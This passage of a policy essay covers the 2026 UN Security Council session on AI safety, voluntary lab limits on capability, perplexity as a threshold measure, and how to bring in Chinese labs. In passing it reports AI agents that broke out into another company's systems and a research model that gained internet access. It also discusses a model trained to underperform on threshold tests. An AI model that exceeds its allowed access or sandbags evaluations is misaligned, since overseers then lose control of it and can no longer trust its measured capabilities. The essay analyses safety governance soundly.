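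The Security Council met two days later at France's request. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the research group Security Council Report, which called the session the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first and Altman second. Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, appeared by video, so both the company whose agents broke out and the company they broke into were represented.

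Altman largely agreed with Bengio but saw two main dangers rather than three: people losing control of the future to AI, and AI concentrating power in too few hands. He asked for common standards on testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare their evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

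The main points of Monday's proposal had left out verification, the hardest part. Altman does not appear to have told the Council who would have access to other countries' models or test logs.

He went further on what companies should do. He said they should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, and that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this test is impossible to pass, because nobody can show that a risk is zero. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, is more practical. It would require labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally the documents would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based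 argument of the kind nuclear and aviation companies make. OpenAI admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

Amodei told the Council that AI could put all of humanity at risk if people managed it badly. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe, but said the problem was bigger than any one company. Altman also promised to slow down when necessary, as OpenAI had done before. When he spoke, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and began after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

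These promises have some substance, but each company decides for itself when they apply. ABC News points out that both companies released new models in the week after their leaders first called for labs to "pace the frontier". The releases were not necessarily hypocritical, since a lab can pause its most dangerous work and still release a safer model, but outsiders had no agreed standard for judging them.

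Governments remained divided over who should set a standard. Trump had rejected global regulation the day before the meeting, while China preferred to work mainly through the UN. France had convened the Council, but either the United States or China could veto binding rules there.

### Standards with or without governments

The labs were already preparing to act without a global agreement. In *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Three days later, Lehane promised that OpenAI would work with other frontier labs on a voluntary effort "with or without government support". He also wanted compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times describes it as a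 self-regulatory body modelled on the regulator of American brokers, the model Hassabis had also chosen in July.

In November 2025 OpenAI had already urged frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles and share what they learned about new risks, comparing this to the development of building and fire codes. It also took part in Appia, an industry effort that OpenAI says aims to make safety practices work across organisations, countries and supply chains. The September proposal was more urgent and added the suggestion that labs might agree to stop.

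Altman and Brockman made that suggestion much more concrete on 30 November. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and move those limits as people became more capable and confidence in safety grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, but the two men left open the exact threshold and how to pass the check.

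The argument for a joint limit is that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, as OpenAI says it did during its own pause. If all the labs follow the same rule, each can spend time on safety without falling behind. In 2023 Altman and Brockman wanted an international organisation to back such a limit, but by November 2026 they wanted the labs to start without one.

### Measuring a limit

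A limit needs a measurement. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, in combination with other tests. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually appear had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely ones. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the proposed limit would set a minimum perplexity.

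Perplexity has two advantages for this purpose. It changes fairly smoothly as models improve, whereas a model can go from failing a task to passing it with little warning. A lab can also calculate perplexity before turning the model into a product.

But labs cannot compare their models' perplexities directly, because different models divide text into different tokens. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with a perplexity of 4, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a perplexity of 5. The first needs 250 × log₂4 = 500 bits to encode the passage, and the second needs 200 × log₂5 ≈ 464. The second model predicts the passage better even though its perplexity is higher. Labs would have to report bits per character or a similar measure instead.

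The labs would also need to use the same text, which none of them had trained on. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict the company's own code, which it can hardly give to competitors. A neutral tester could keep a private collection of text and run each lab's model on it. The institutes' network could plausibly do this, since its members already recommend keeping some test questions private.

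Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Perplexity mainly measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs then use reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks such as programming or research. If the agreed limit covered only perplexity, a lab that reached it could shift its effort to this second stage and keep making its model more capable. The second stage is the part of training that worries OpenAI most, and the part for which it wanted safety documents in September.

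Gaming would also be unusual, because a lab near the threshold would want its model to look weaker than it is and could train it to predict the test material badly. Testers normally look for cheating that makes a model seem better, since labs usually want high scores. Using other tests alongside perplexity would help with both problems, but a model can underperform on those too. Kaplan's offer to collaborate and his publication of Anthropic's numbers are still encouraging. The two companies disagreed about how to measure a limit, and Anthropic had given outsiders some data to help them judge the question.

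### Can labs replace an international body?

OpenAI's Lehane wrote that industry standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards and democratic oversight, and Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". But labs can do some of the preparatory work faster than governments because they have the models, the people who understand them and the records of what has gone wrong.

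OpenAI's comparison with fire codes supports this up to a point. American fire insurers published a model building code in 1905, and many cities later made it law. But the insurers had to pay when buildings burned down, so they had a strong reason to make the code strict. An AI lab would bear only part of the losses from a disaster and would earn much of the profit from a more capable model.

The labs may also need governments sooner than Lehane's promise implies. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to hold back better products could look like cartel behavior even if the purpose were safety. Congress could exempt such agreements, or a regulator could supervise them. Without either, cautious lawyers might limit the labs to sharing test methods and incident reports, which would be useful but would not stop a lab from crossing a threshold.

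An agreement among labs would prepare for a public body if outsiders could check the measurements. CAISI and its partners could then take over tests that had already worked. If the labs kept the results to themselves, governments might conclude that the industry had the problem under control and do nothing. Washington is particularly likely to respond this way, since it already opposes international rules. The same agreement could have either effect, depending on who holds the test data and whether a lab that breaks the limit has to tell anyone.

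### Reaching Chinese labs

A limit that covered only American labs might not hold for long. In April CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. If American labs stopped at a threshold for a year and DeepSeek kept up its pace, DeepSeek would reach the threshold after eight months and be four months ahead by the end of the year. Yildirim reports that Trump argued against slowing down because China might race ahead, and that a slowdown would need some form of coordination with Beijing to gain serious support in the US government.

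Chinese labs might have less reason to refuse than this suggests. A limit they have not reached would restrict them little at first, and it would keep their American competitors from getting further ahead. They would be more reluctant once they reached the limit, especially if an American office judged their safeguards. A Chinese company would also need its government's approval, or at least its tolerance, before promising a group of American competitors that it would stop.

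OpenAI's first proposed check would cause a particular problem for the many Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. They can show that people are able to monitor a model before its release, but anyone can run it unmonitored afterwards. Lehane has said that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models do not compete at the frontier. That answer would no longer be enough once an open model reached the threshold. The labs would then have to either exempt it, which would leave a large gap, or ask its developer not to publish it, which Beijing might see as an attempt to suppress its most successful products.

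There are several ways to bring Chinese labs in, none of them quick. The two governments could negotiate a threshold in their dialogue and each apply it at home. Customers in other countries could ask both American and Chinese suppliers for evidence that they follow the standards. China could also have its own institutes measure its models by the agreed method and publish the results.

Published Chinese models would be easier to measure than closed American ones. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can calculate its perplexity on a text of their choice, without asking the developer or either government. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to do this for a closed model. Neither side can measure the other's unreleased models this way, and those are the most likely to cross a limit first.
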